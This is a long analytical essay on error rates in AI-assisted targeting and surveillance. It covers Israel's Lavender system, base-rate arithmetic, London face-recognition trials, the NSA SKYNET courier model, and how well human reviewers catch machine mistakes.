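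In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official who had not seen the film gave a more specific reply. He described seven stages, which were intelligence analysis, verification by a separate intelligence officer, operational planning, legal review, a commander's decision, a last check before the strike, and a review afterwards. He said the film's witnesses had worked only in intelligence analysis and could not know what later happened to their targets.

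This is a fair caveat about their estimates of civilian deaths, because planners can change the weapon or the timing, but it is less convincing on whether the target is a fighter. The lawyers and the commander mostly decide whether a strike on a fighter is acceptable, and they rely on the intelligence staff's judgment that he is one. If an analyst wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter, the main safeguard is the officer who verifies the file. One source in the 2024 investigation also said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes, which is hard to reconcile with a role limited to analysis.

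Outside analysts have been unable to resolve the dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, concludes that the army used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, describes Lavender as a tool that helps build profiles of people, which the army analyses before any strike. The Jerusalem Post mentions a report that senior officers had debated the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny. If accurate, that report suggests the doubts extended beyond a few disaffected analysts.

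In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Any such finding depends on whose description of the tool is accurate.

### The wrong building

Even if the army has marked the right man, it still has to find him. The officers said that surveillance systems linked each person in Gaza to a family house, and that tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked person came home. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) likewise lists a tool for notifying soldiers when to attack. One officer told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

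The alert can be wrong if the address is out of date, someone else has the phone, or the system gets the phone's location wrong. The army has not said how it locates phones in Gaza or how large the errors are, but the common methods have known limits.

A phone that uses satellites to find its position is usually accurate to about five metres under an open sky. Between tall buildings, reflected signals can increase the error to tens of metres, and indoors the phone may get no position at all. Position estimates from a phone network's own signals are generally less accurate. Gaza's networks still used 2G technology when the war began, and a 2G tower measures distance in steps of about 550 metres because it times signals in units of 3.7 microseconds, in which a radio wave can travel about 550 metres and back. In a city, combining measurements from several towers can narrow the position to within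 roughly 50 metres to a few hundred metres. Aircraft that pick up the phone's signal directly may locate it much more accurately.

In a dense city, these distances cover many homes. Before the war, the Gaza Strip had about 2.3 million people on 365 square kilometres, an average of 6,300 per square kilometre. At that density, a circle with a radius of 50 metres contains about 50 people, and one with a radius of 300 metres contains about 1,800. Gaza City and the refugee camps were far more crowded. A horizontal position also doesn't show which floor a phone is on.

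A home-arrival alert needs less precision than a search, because the system already has an address and only has to check whether the phone is near it. But someone must choose the radius that counts as home. A radius of 20 metres would miss many arrivals when the phone's recorded position was inaccurate, while 100 metres would report a man as home when he was visiting a neighbour or queuing for bread at the end of the street.

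An alert that a man is home can also be out of date by the time of the strike. B. said the air force would come at five in the morning and bomb all the houses that officers had marked. A man whose phone was detected at home at nine in the evening had eight hours to leave before the strike. If he left his phone behind, it would still appear to confirm that he was there. The magazine reports that on several occasions the target was not inside when the bombs fell, because officers had not verified his location in real time. His family could still be in the house, and the army might have known they were there.

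Uncertainty about which building a target is in can also widen the attack. B. recalled that early in the war the army destroyed four buildings when it knew the target was in one of them. Three of those buildings would have been the wrong ones even if the intelligence about the man was entirely correct.

The army says it checks surveillance or intelligence one last time before each strike, which could catch some of these errors. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that the air force sometimes redirected missiles already in flight when civilians unexpectedly appeared. However, a drone can show people in the street but not whether a particular man is asleep on the second floor. To confirm that, the army would need a recent sighting, an intercepted call in his voice or an informant, and it could hardly obtain such evidence for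 each of thousands of junior targets.

### Were earlier lists any better?

Supporters of Lavender can reply that people also make bad lists, because analysts misread names, trust informants with grudges and see what they expect to see. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument for October 2023, when officers described an atmosphere of revenge, although the people who choose the system's labels and threshold may be angry too.

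No accuracy figure for the army's earlier lists is public, so nobody can say whether 10% was better or worse. The comparison would also be uneven, because the older method covered a few dozen senior men on whom the army had collected intelligence for years, while Lavender covered junior men about whom the army knew little. Human analysts might well have done worse than Lavender on the junior men, especially in a hurry.

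A lower error rate could still produce more mistakes if the list of targets is longer. A 20% error rate on a list of 50 people would put ten at risk by mistake, while a 10% error rate on a list of tens of thousands would put thousands at risk. Ben Daniel (2026) similarly argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that scale is a greater danger than machine error. He cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is at least three times as many per day. But these totals include buildings and other sites, and do not show how many targets came from Lavender.

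It is also unclear from the public evidence whether, without the software, there would have been fewer strikes on family homes or less selective ones. By Ben Daniel's account, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that he did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets." Ben Daniel concludes that AI supplied the targets the government wanted. But the exchange also suggests that the army might have bombed heavily without those targets, perhaps with less information about who was inside the buildings. One officer said he found strikes on Lavender's junior targets more ethical than destroying evacuated high-rises for deterrence.

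The army could at least measure the accuracy of the two methods. It would draw random samples from a list made by analysts and a list made by software, covering people of similar rank in the same period. Reviewers who did not know which method had produced each name would then judge whether the person had a continuous combat function, using evidence that neither method had used. They would need about 700 names from each list to reliably detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%. They would have to report unresolved cases separately and give results for each threshold. A sample of people on neither list would show how many fighters each method missed.

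For each strike, the army would need to record who was carrying the phone, when someone last confirmed the target's location, and whether he was in the building when the bomb hit. Some of this information may be in its intelligence files and post-strike reviews, but for many of the dead it probably no longer exists.

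## Why a low error rate can still flag mostly civilians

If fighters are rare enough, software that flags only 1% of civilians will still produce a list made up mostly of civilians. Laboratories usually report this kind of error rate, the share of innocent people a system flags. Lavender's reported 10% error rate is instead the share of names on its list that were wrongly included.

### Working out precision

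In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people, 5,000 are fighters. Software correctly flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians, which is a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 4,750 fighters (95% of 5,000) and 9,950 civilians (1% of 995,000), so only 32% of the 14,700 people flagged are fighters.

The same sum works for any population. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of fighters the software finds and *f* the false positive rate, then

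precision = (*b* × *t*) ÷ (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of the population who are fighters and get flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are civilians and get flagged.

The table shows the results at lower false positive rates. The last column is for a search that also finds 95% of its targets, but whose only targets are 50 senior commanders. Anyone else on the list counts as a mistake.

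| False positive rate | Civilians flagged | Precision, 5,000 fighters | Precision, 50 commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,950 | 32% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 83% | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 98% | 32% |

Finding more of the fighters would barely improve the list's precision. If the software found all 5,000 instead of 95% of them, precision at a 1% false positive rate would rise from 32% to 33%. For nine in ten names on the list to be correct, the army would have to cut the false positive rate to about one civilian in 1,900.

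An army could also search where fighters are more common. In a district of 10,000 people with 1,000 fighters, the software with the 1% rate would flag 950 fighters and 90 civilians, a precision of 91%. Armies seldom search a population at random, which is the best argument against dismissing such systems altogether because of the base rate. But the improvement depends on knowing where the fighters are, and that intelligence may be wrong as well.

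An army doesn't know the base rate either. If its commanders believed that the city held 20,000 fighters, they would expect a list of 28,800 names, about two-thirds of them correct. If the city actually held only 5,000 fighters, they would get 14,700 names, and about two-thirds would be civilians. The short list ought to make them doubt their estimate. They might instead conclude that the software was missing fighters and lower the threshold for flagging someone, which would add more civilians to the list.

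### The same false alert rate at London's stations

In February 2026 the British Transport Police, Britain's railway police, began a trial of live face recognition in the concourses of large London stations. By late June the cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The Metropolitan Police had a similar rate of one false alert per 300,000 faces, but about 99.5% of its alerts were correct.

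By August, the trial had scanned over half a million faces and still produced only one alert, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). The force's statement that month, quoted in full in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026), confirms that no alert had led to a match but doesn't give the number of alerts. At the end of September, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported one false match, no arrests directly from face recognition and a cost of £320,000.

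One alert is too few to establish either the false-alert rate or the precision. With one false alert in 500,000 faces, the actual false-alert rate could plausibly be as high as one in 90,000, and a precision of zero out of one is little evidence of whether the next alert would be correct. The absence of true alerts is stronger evidence. The Metropolitan Police's cameras produced about one true alert for every 1,700 faces in 2026. At that rate, 500,000 faces on the streets would have produced nearly 300 true alerts.

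British Transport Police told Jaffer that it had set a "deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people. That can't explain the difference, because its FAQ gives the threshold as 0.64 on NEC's NeoFace software, and the Metropolitan Police use the same setting on software from the same company. The watchlist is a more likely cause. The FAQ limits it to people of interest to British Transport Police, with photos from the force's own custody records, and the trial concentrates on serious offences. People wanted only by other forces are not on it, and officers arrested four such people during the deployments without help from the cameras.

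The cameras may also have missed wanted people. If they recognised 79% of those who passed, as NeoFace did with volunteers at this threshold, the chance of missing two in a row would be only about 4%, so probably no more than one passed. If recognition in a concourse was as low as 30%, it would not be very surprising if eight had passed without an alert.

If nobody on the list walks past, every alert is false, however good the software is. Even when the base rate is low, most alerts can be true if the false positive rate is much lower still, as on London's streets, where true alerts outnumber false ones by more than 180 to one. The number of true alerts also changes with the place and the day. In the extracts from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), city-centre cameras with lists of roughly 9,000 faces raised one alert per 3,100 faces scanned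 on 29 December and one per 900 a week later, and the force recorded all of them as true. At a smaller shopping precinct, cameras scanned 1,824 people and raised no alerts.

Official documents sometimes confuse the share of passers-by who are wrongly flagged with the share of alerts that are wrong. The British Transport Police FAQ cites the Metropolitan Police's experience as showing that "approximately 1 in 230,000 recognitions" is incorrect. Most readers would take a recognition to be an alert. But College of Policing's *Terminology* defines the false alert rate as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who pass the camera. Parliament's research office, POST, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, so one alert in 208 was false. That is still a good record, but the error rate is about 1,100 times higher than the FAQ implies.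 An officer who believed that only one alert in 230,000 was wrong would have little reason to listen to someone who said he had been misidentified.

### Looking for couriers in Pakistan's phone records

Armies and intelligence agencies rarely publish the numbers needed for this calculation. One exception is *SKYNET*, a 2012 presentation by the US National Security Agency that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. It describes using phone records from Pakistan to look for al-Qaeda couriers. The agency ran its software on 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, and one person may have several.

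The agency had very few couriers to learn from. According to the NSA slides, it used seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers belonging to known couriers, and 100,000 randomly drawn selectors whose users it assumed were innocent. For each courier in turn, it trained the software to distinguish the other couriers from ordinary Pakistanis, then checked how highly the software ranked the one it had held back. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* adds that the software used 80 variables for each phone user.

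The agency reported the false positive rate at the threshold where the software missed half of the couriers. Its simplest method compared each phone with the average courier. A better method, a random forest, combined the results of many decision trees, each of which sorted phones by a series of yes-or-no questions about their use. The agency then added training examples from its own intelligence reports. The table scales the results up to all 55 million phones.

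| Method | False positive rate | Innocent phones flagged out of 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier, better version | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, with added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

With a false positive rate of 0.008%, the best version would still have flagged 4,400 innocent phones. Nobody has published how many couriers there were, but if there were 1,000, it would have flagged 500 of them, and only 10% of its flags would have been correct. For the version with a rate of 0.18%, the share would have been 0.5%. For even half of the best version's flags to be correct, there would have to have been 8,800 couriers in Pakistan.

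### How far to trust the courier test

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the software. According to Popular Science, the agency trained the software on all of the ordinary phones, then tested whether it could find the missing courier among them. A random forest can nearly memorise its training examples, so it would easily dismiss phones it had already learned were innocent. It would probably make more mistakes on new phones, in which case the figures of 99,000 and 4,400 are both too low.

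The sample also included only seven couriers, so the threshold at which the software misses half of them depends on the scores of three or four people. A false positive rate of 0.008% among 100,000 phones is eight phones. With so few, even if the threshold were exactly right, the number of false positives among 55 million phones could by chance be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. If the seven couriers worked for the same network and travelled the same routes, finding the seventh would be much easier than finding a courier from another group.

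The added examples have a different weakness, because the NSA chose them partly for the behaviour it wanted the software to discover. It searched its reports for the word "courier" and kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A better score after adding these examples may mean only that the software had learned the analysts' idea of how a courier travels.

Another error could instead have made the false positive rate look too high. Some of the 100,000 random phones may have belonged to couriers the agency didn't know about, and the test would have counted any it flagged as false positives. Couriers must have been too rare for this to have changed the result much, but with only eight false positives, even one such courier would matter a little.

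The presentation names one man whose phone records could easily resemble a courier's. The Intercept (2015) identified him as Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide showed his photo, a watch list number, the label "member of Al-Qa'ida" and where he worked. Zaidan, who denied the label, had reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda throughout his career and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A journalist with such sources travels to the places where militants live and talks to the people around them. Because Zaidan was already on a watch list, the agency could count finding him as evidence that the software worked.

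### A lead or a list of targets?

Defenders of such a programme can reply that it produced leads for analysts, and that nobody meant to treat every phone above a threshold as a courier's. The documents give this some support. According to ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), another set of NSA slides describes three stages, the last of which is "analytic triage". Those slides list the courier model alongside other signals, including frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that people often switch off, and phones that only receive calls. Each of these other signals has innocent explanations, such as power cuts or a lack of money for calls, which is a good reason to have a person check the results.

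The agency also judged the software by the 100 phones it ranked highest out of the 55 million. The agency was already monitoring six of them, compared with an expected 0.13 in a random 100. For an analyst with time to examine 100 phones, the software's list would be much more useful than a random one. Ball's objection applies less to this test, because nearly all of the 55 million phones were new to the software.

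It is weaker evidence of how many of the 100 phones belonged to couriers. The other 94 may have belonged to couriers unknown to the agency or to innocent people, and the six may not all have belonged to couriers either. If 0.13% of the 55 million phones were under surveillance, that would be about 70,000 phones, and the agency was presumably watching most of them for other reasons.

With 4,400 innocent people and 500 couriers on the list, analysts would have had to remove about 89% of the innocent people, without losing any couriers, just to make half of the remaining names correct. The list could still have helped them decide whom to investigate, but using it to decide whom to kill could have been disastrous. Despite the title of Privacy International's article, the slides don't show that the agency's scores led to a strike on anyone.

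### Running the sum backwards for Gaza

The same arithmetic can give a rough false positive rate for Lavender. By the officers' figures, its list of 37,000 people contained 3,700 mistakes and 33,300 correct names.

Nearly half of Gaza's 2.3 million people were under 18, which leaves about 600,000 adult men. If the 33,300 fighters Lavender found were the only ones, the other 566,700 men were civilians, and it wrongly marked 3,700 of them, which is 0.65%, or about one in 150. If it missed as many fighters as it found, the rate rises only to 0.69%, so the number it missed hardly affects the rate.

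The army could therefore have used the same figures to say, truthfully, that its software left more than 99% of civilian men off the list. The list would still have included 3,700 civilian men by mistake, because there were so many to check that even a small share came to thousands. Limiting the mistakes to 100 would have required a false positive rate of about one in 5,700.

The estimate depends on the 10% figure. If 20% of the list was wrong, the false positive rate would be 1.3%. The calculation also counts everyone on the list as an adult man, which slightly overstates the rate if some were minors.

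A 90% precision would not hold in a place where fighters are rarer. On these figures, at least 5.6% of Gaza's adult men were fighters, compared with 0.5% of people in the imaginary city. Software that had Lavender's estimated false positive rate of 0.65% and found 95% of the fighters there would flag about 6,500 civilians and 4,750 fighters. Its precision would be 42%, even though it distinguished fighters from civilians just as well. An army that bought such a system because of its record in Gaza and used it in a place like this city would get a much less precise list. So would an army that used it in Gaza to look for a few hundred missile specialists.

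### Checking the same people again

All of these sums count each person once. A permanent camera at a checkpoint scans the same people every day, and software that works on phone data can score them again whenever new records arrive. The formula for searching a long watchlist applies again, with *k* independent checks in place of *N* faces and *f* as the false positive rate of each check. An innocent person's chance of at least one false flag is

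1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

A man who passes a camera twice a day makes 730 passes a year. If the camera falsely flags 0.1% of passes, he has a 52% chance of being flagged at least once that year. At the London rate of one in 300,000, his chance is 0.24%. But if a million civilians each passed such a camera twice a day, there would still be nearly seven false alerts a day, or about 2,400 a year. London's police had about ten a year because they scanned three million faces, far fewer than the 730 million scans a year in this example.

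Repeated scans also help the system find its real targets. If it misses a wanted man 21% of the time and the scans are independent, he will get past two scans without an alert only about 4% of the time.

Errors in repeated checks of the same person usually aren't independent, so the same innocent people can be flagged repeatedly. Someone who closely resembles a wanted person today will still resemble them tomorrow, which is probably why one woman set off five of the seven false alerts in the test of Corsight's software. Phone data has a similar problem, because a teacher whose cousin is in Hamas could be flagged again next week for the same connection.

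In one imaginary crowd, every innocent person has a 0.1% chance of a false flag at each check. In another, 1% of innocent people look like someone on the list and have a 10% chance, while the rest have none. The average is 0.1% in both crowds, so scanning each person once could not distinguish the two.

| Checks per person | Flagged at least once, equal risk | Flagged at least once, risk limited to lookalikes |
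|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 730 | 52% | 1.0% |

The total number of false alerts is the same in both crowds. Over a year, half of the people in the first crowd would trigger a false alert, most of them only once or twice. In the second crowd, 99 people in 100 would never trigger one, and the remaining person would trigger 73 on average. Someone in the majority might reasonably conclude from experience that the system never makes mistakes.

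If a list keeps every name ever added to it, the number of civilians on it depends on whether the software repeats its mistakes. Suppose the software scores the million people in the city every week at a false positive rate of 0.1%. After a year, the list has 995 civilians if the software makes the same mistakes every week, and about 50,000 if its mistakes are independent from week to week. Real systems should fall between the two, since a man's relatives stay the same but his phone and address may change.

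The obvious safeguard is to require a second match before acting. If errors were independent, this would cut the false positive rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million. In the crowd with lookalikes, the rate would fall only to one in 10,000, a hundred times what the army expected, and everyone flagged would be a lookalike. A different kind of evidence, such as a fingerprint, would help more than another picture of the same face. Checkpoint staff could also record that they had cleared a man, so that the next alert against the same stored photo didn't restart the process, but this would work only if somebody had recognised the first alert as a mistake.

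## How well people catch the machine's mistakes

Armies usually answer worries about such errors by promising that a person approves every target. US Central Command has given this assurance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, and so has the Israeli army. How much this approval helps depends on whether the person has information that the machine lacked. An officer who gets the same picture and a similarity score can do little more than repeat the software's comparison. If he has a recent sighting, an intercepted call or the man himself in front of him, he can find out that the software was wrong. A 20-second check, like the one officers described for Lavender, leaves no time to look for such evidence.

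### Why false matches look right

A false match is usually someone who looks like the wanted person, and a larger database contains more such people. If one man in 10,000 looks enough like a suspect to fool a careful observer, a database of a million men contains about 100 lookalikes, and the search is designed to rank them first.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues measured this effect with police mugshots in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). They searched a database for men who were not in it and recorded how similar the closest stranger was to each man, on the scale where 1 means identical vectors. The average similarity was 0.18 with 500 photos in the database, 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with about 24,000.

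Better algorithms make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to spot. A poor algorithm may match two men because the same shadow falls across both faces, and a reviewer can see at once that their noses differ. A good algorithm doesn't make that error, so most of the strangers it wrongly matches really do look alike. Argueta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which examiners reviewed lists of candidates from older and newer software. With the newer software's lists, examiners picked the right person less often when he was on the list, and rejected the whole list less often when he wasn't.

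### A test with 801 reviewers

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (October 2026), Edakoth, Howard and colleagues reported how often people catch the mistakes of current commercial facial recognition software. They ran four algorithms on passport-style photos of about 2,100 people and collected pairs of strangers whom the software scored as similar. They grouped these pairs by the strictest threshold each would pass and took the three highest-scoring pairs in each group for each algorithm.

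The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing two different people and three showing the same person, and rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. They had no time limit and did not know what the algorithm had decided.

| Threshold the false match would pass | Share of false matches that reviewers accepted |
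|---|---|
| One false match in 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons | 8.5% |
| One in 10,000 to 100,000 | About 10% |
| One in 100,000 to 1 million | 21% |

Even in the strictest band, untrained people caught almost 80% of the false matches, which is a good argument for having a reviewer. But the share they missed more than doubled between the most lenient band and the strictest. (The paper's discussion says at one point that detection fell by more than half. By its own results, detection fell from about 91% to 79%.)

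A strict threshold is still much safer overall. With a threshold of one false match in 1,000 comparisons, reviewers who missed about 9% of false matches would let through roughly one per 11,000 comparisons. At one in 100,000, they would miss at least 21% but let through about one per 480,000, some 40 times fewer. It would be wrong, though, to raise the threshold and assume that reviewers were still catching nine false matches in ten.

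The reviewers also rejected a third of the pairs that showed the same person. Nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged the reviewers to answer "different". A police force or army that acted only when such reviewers agreed with the software would lose many correct matches.

Reviewers seemed to find some algorithms' mistakes more convincing than others'. In the strictest band, they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% from the algorithm with the highest rate, although all four were similarly accurate. But each algorithm contributed only three pairs to that band, so one pair of people who look almost identical could account for much of the gap.

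Conditions in a war would mostly be worse than in the study. The study's photos were sharp and frontal, and its collection was small compared with a national database, which would contain closer lookalikes. Edakoth and colleagues note that operational reviewers often see the algorithm's decision, which may make them less likely to reject it. But the study used the hardest pairs in each band, and trained examiners would probably do better than its volunteers.

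Training does not solve the problem, though. In another study that Argueta and colleagues cite, professional examiners compared a face with the eight most similar passport photos from a collection of more than a million, and found the right person about 70% of the time. The software that picked those photos predated deep learning, so the lookalikes were probably easier to reject than the ones software picks today.

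### Asking a witness to confirm the match

Police often check a match by showing the person's photo to a witness in a line-up. This check is not independent evidence, because the software has already chosen someone who resembles the culprit and the witness also chooses by resemblance.

Argueta and colleagues tested the effect in July 2026 with 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame. Each participant studied a photo of a "suspect" and then sorted eight other photos into those that showed him and those that didn't. After a minute's break, they looked at six photos one at a time and said whether each was the suspect. Five were "fillers", people whom the police would know to be innocent. The sixth was either the suspect or the closest-matching stranger from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photos.

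| Sixth photo | Chose the sixth photo | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Closest stranger among 500 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Closest stranger among 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Closest stranger among 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

With the largest database, participants picked the innocent lookalike in 21 of 104 line-ups, more than twice as often as the average filler. In a real case, choosing a filler harms nobody because the police know the witness is mistaken, but choosing the lookalike appears to confirm the software's result and may get him arrested.

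Increasing the database from 500 photos to 5,000 made almost no difference, so the evidence that size matters comes mainly from the largest database. Its photos came from a later version of the mugshot collection, and two of the six suspects in that part of the experiment were new. With so few suspects, one very close lookalike could raise the percentage noticeably. The photos also showed only Black men, because the collection had more pictures of them than of any other group. The evidence for the paper's claim that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes is weaker still. People who chose someone from the line-up drawn from 24,000 photos rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the line-up drawn from 500, a difference that chance could explain.

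The direction of the result is still plausible, and police databases are far larger. In Gaza, Israeli soldiers asked prisoners to name suspected Hamas members. If soldiers instead showed a prisoner a photo of a man the software had already matched, and asked whether he was the commander the prisoner knew, a yes would have the same weakness as an identification from a line-up.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

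American police forces usually treat a face match as a lead for a detective to investigate, so a wrongful arrest that follows has passed at least one human check. Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search flagged them and a witness mistakenly identified them.

In the Robert Williams case in Michigan, the state police searched 49 million photos and got a list of 243 candidates. The examiner chose the ninth, passing over eight people the software had rated as more similar, and so did not simply accept the software's top match. The more damaging assumption was that the culprit was on the list at all, since a search without a similarity threshold returns candidates even when the culprit is not in the database. Research on Australian government examiners, which Argueta and colleagues also describe, found that longer lists led to more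 false alarms and fewer correct choices.

A facial recognition search matched surveillance video to an old booking photo of Porcha Woodruff. Police then put an old driving-licence photo of her in a line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked it. They arrested Woodruff even though she had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime and the victim had not mentioned a pregnancy. The charges were later dropped. Someone who compared the victim's description with Woodruff herself, instead of comparing old photos, could have stopped the arrest.

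These cases show how review fails but not how often. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to establish whether such arrests were becoming more common and concluded that the data were insufficient to tell (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). The American Civil Liberties Union had documented ten cases in eight states by the end of 2024, but its list includes only cases that reached the courts or the press. An automated search of a public incident database gave counts from 15 to 71 for 2024 alone. The total number of facial recognition searches is also unknown. Seven federal agencies made about 60,000 over roughly five years, but state and local police, who carry out most searches, publish no overall count.

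Lawmakers and courts have started to require other evidence before a line-up. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a line-up for a suspect found by face recognition unless other evidence also points to that person. Under the 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Both rules are meant to make the second check independent of the first, and targeting officers could adopt the same requirement.

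### Advice on whether to kill

Accepting a convincing lookalike is an error of perception. People also accept a machine's advice after seeing evidence against it. This automation bias is more worrying than misperception because it can affect decisions about any kind of target.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments, with 558 people, on how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each with a symbol that marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, and had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their minds.

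When the robot's answer differed from theirs, participants switched to it in most cases, including about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, no better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and making it more humanlike raised trust only modestly.

Participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, so they had good reason to doubt themselves, and nobody had told them the robot was guessing. An analyst who has studied a house for a week should be harder to sway. The participants also weren't trained drone crews, and there appears to be no public replication with serving targeting staff. The experiment shows how readily uncertain people defer to a machine, but not how often targeting staff would do so in a real operations room.

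Managers sometimes propose that reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the software's. This experiment makes that common safeguard look weaker, because the participants did commit to an answer first and most then deferred to the software. It would be safer to keep the first answer on file and send any disagreement to a third person.

Deferring to software can seem sensible to reviewers because a reviewer who improves a list may still be wrong about most of the names he rejects. Suppose he receives 100 names, 90 of them fighters and 10 civilians, and performs as well as the volunteers did on the hardest faces. He would approve about 60 fighters and two civilians, raising the list's precision from 90% to 97%. He would also reject about 30 fighters and eight civilians, so a commander who later learned who they were would find that about four in five rejections were wrong. If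 99.5% of the names were fighters, matching the precision of London's cameras, nearly 99% of his rejections would be wrong.

A reviewer in that position soon learns to agree with the software. He may keep agreeing after the threshold drops or the population changes, when half of the names in front of him are civilians and the screen may look the same as before. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, warns that operators can't be relied on to notice the errors that domain shift causes.

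The penalties for the two kinds of mistake also differ. An officer who rejects a real fighter may have to explain himself to his superiors if that fighter later kills soldiers, but if he approves a civilian, the mistake may never come to light. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a European think tank paper, lists such incentives alongside automation bias among the reasons oversight can formally satisfy the rules and still fail.

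### A hundred targets a day

Suppose a team has to review 100 targets a day. At 20 seconds each, one person finishes in 33 minutes. At 30 minutes each, the work takes 50 hours, so the team needs seven people on eight-hour shifts. If two people have to examine each file separately, it needs 13. If only one officer has the authority to approve strikes, he has less than five minutes for each target in an eight-hour day, even if the rules require a longer review.

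Suppose ten of the 100 are civilians, and the short check catches one of them and the long check catches eight. These detection rates are invented, since no army has published real ones. The short check would then miss nine civilians each day and the long check two, so the additional 49 hours of work would save seven people, or one for about every seven hours of an analyst's time.

Half an hour is little time to spend when a life is at stake, but the total grows with the number of targets. If software nominates 1,000 targets a day, reviewing each for half an hour takes 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Careful review of ten times as many names takes ten times as many staff, even though generating them with software does not. An army that buys the software without adding reviewers is in effect choosing to shorten each review.

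Speed is one of Maven's main selling points. In a video described by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, praised Maven for bringing potential targets into a single workflow. Staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Much of that effort was surely wasted, and copying by hand causes its own errors. But each transfer also gave someone a chance to notice that the coordinates didn't match the picture, so a faster process needs a deliberate check to replace those chances.

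Spending half an hour comparing the same two faces would probably achieve little. In the research on Australian examiners, faster judgments were more accurate, most likely because easy cases get quick answers. A targeting officer needs the time to gather information the software didn't have, such as who has the phone now, whether the address is still right, or why a man's calls follow an unusual pattern.

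### Where review works

Human review can prevent harm when the reviewer has time, independent evidence and the freedom to overrule the machine. London's officers had all of these when they decided not to stop four of the ten people the cameras wrongly flagged. They could look at the person as well as the photo, and they had little to lose by letting someone walk on.

People also notice things that face recognition software may ignore. Edakoth and colleagues mention scars, marks and tattoos. A soldier at a checkpoint can also check height, age, voice and documents, while an analyst looking at a rooftop through a drone camera can check almost none of these. Human review should therefore work better before a detention than before a strike.

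Software might also improve the checks. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how "in a perfect world" machines would take over technical detail and leave people more time for decisions such as whether a strike is lawful. But commanders may use the hours saved to ask for more targets, in which case the reviewers would gain no time.

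An army could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by adding files it knows to be false to the daily queue, with a safeguard to stop any of them from reaching a pilot. Five a day would give 100 in 20 days. If the reviewers approved 21 of them, the true miss rate would probably be between about 13% and 29%. That estimate is imprecise, but good enough to show whether reviewers are catching errors or approving almost everything. The planted files would also remind reviewers that the next name might be wrong, which is hard to remember after a month of correct ones.

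### The Washington hearing

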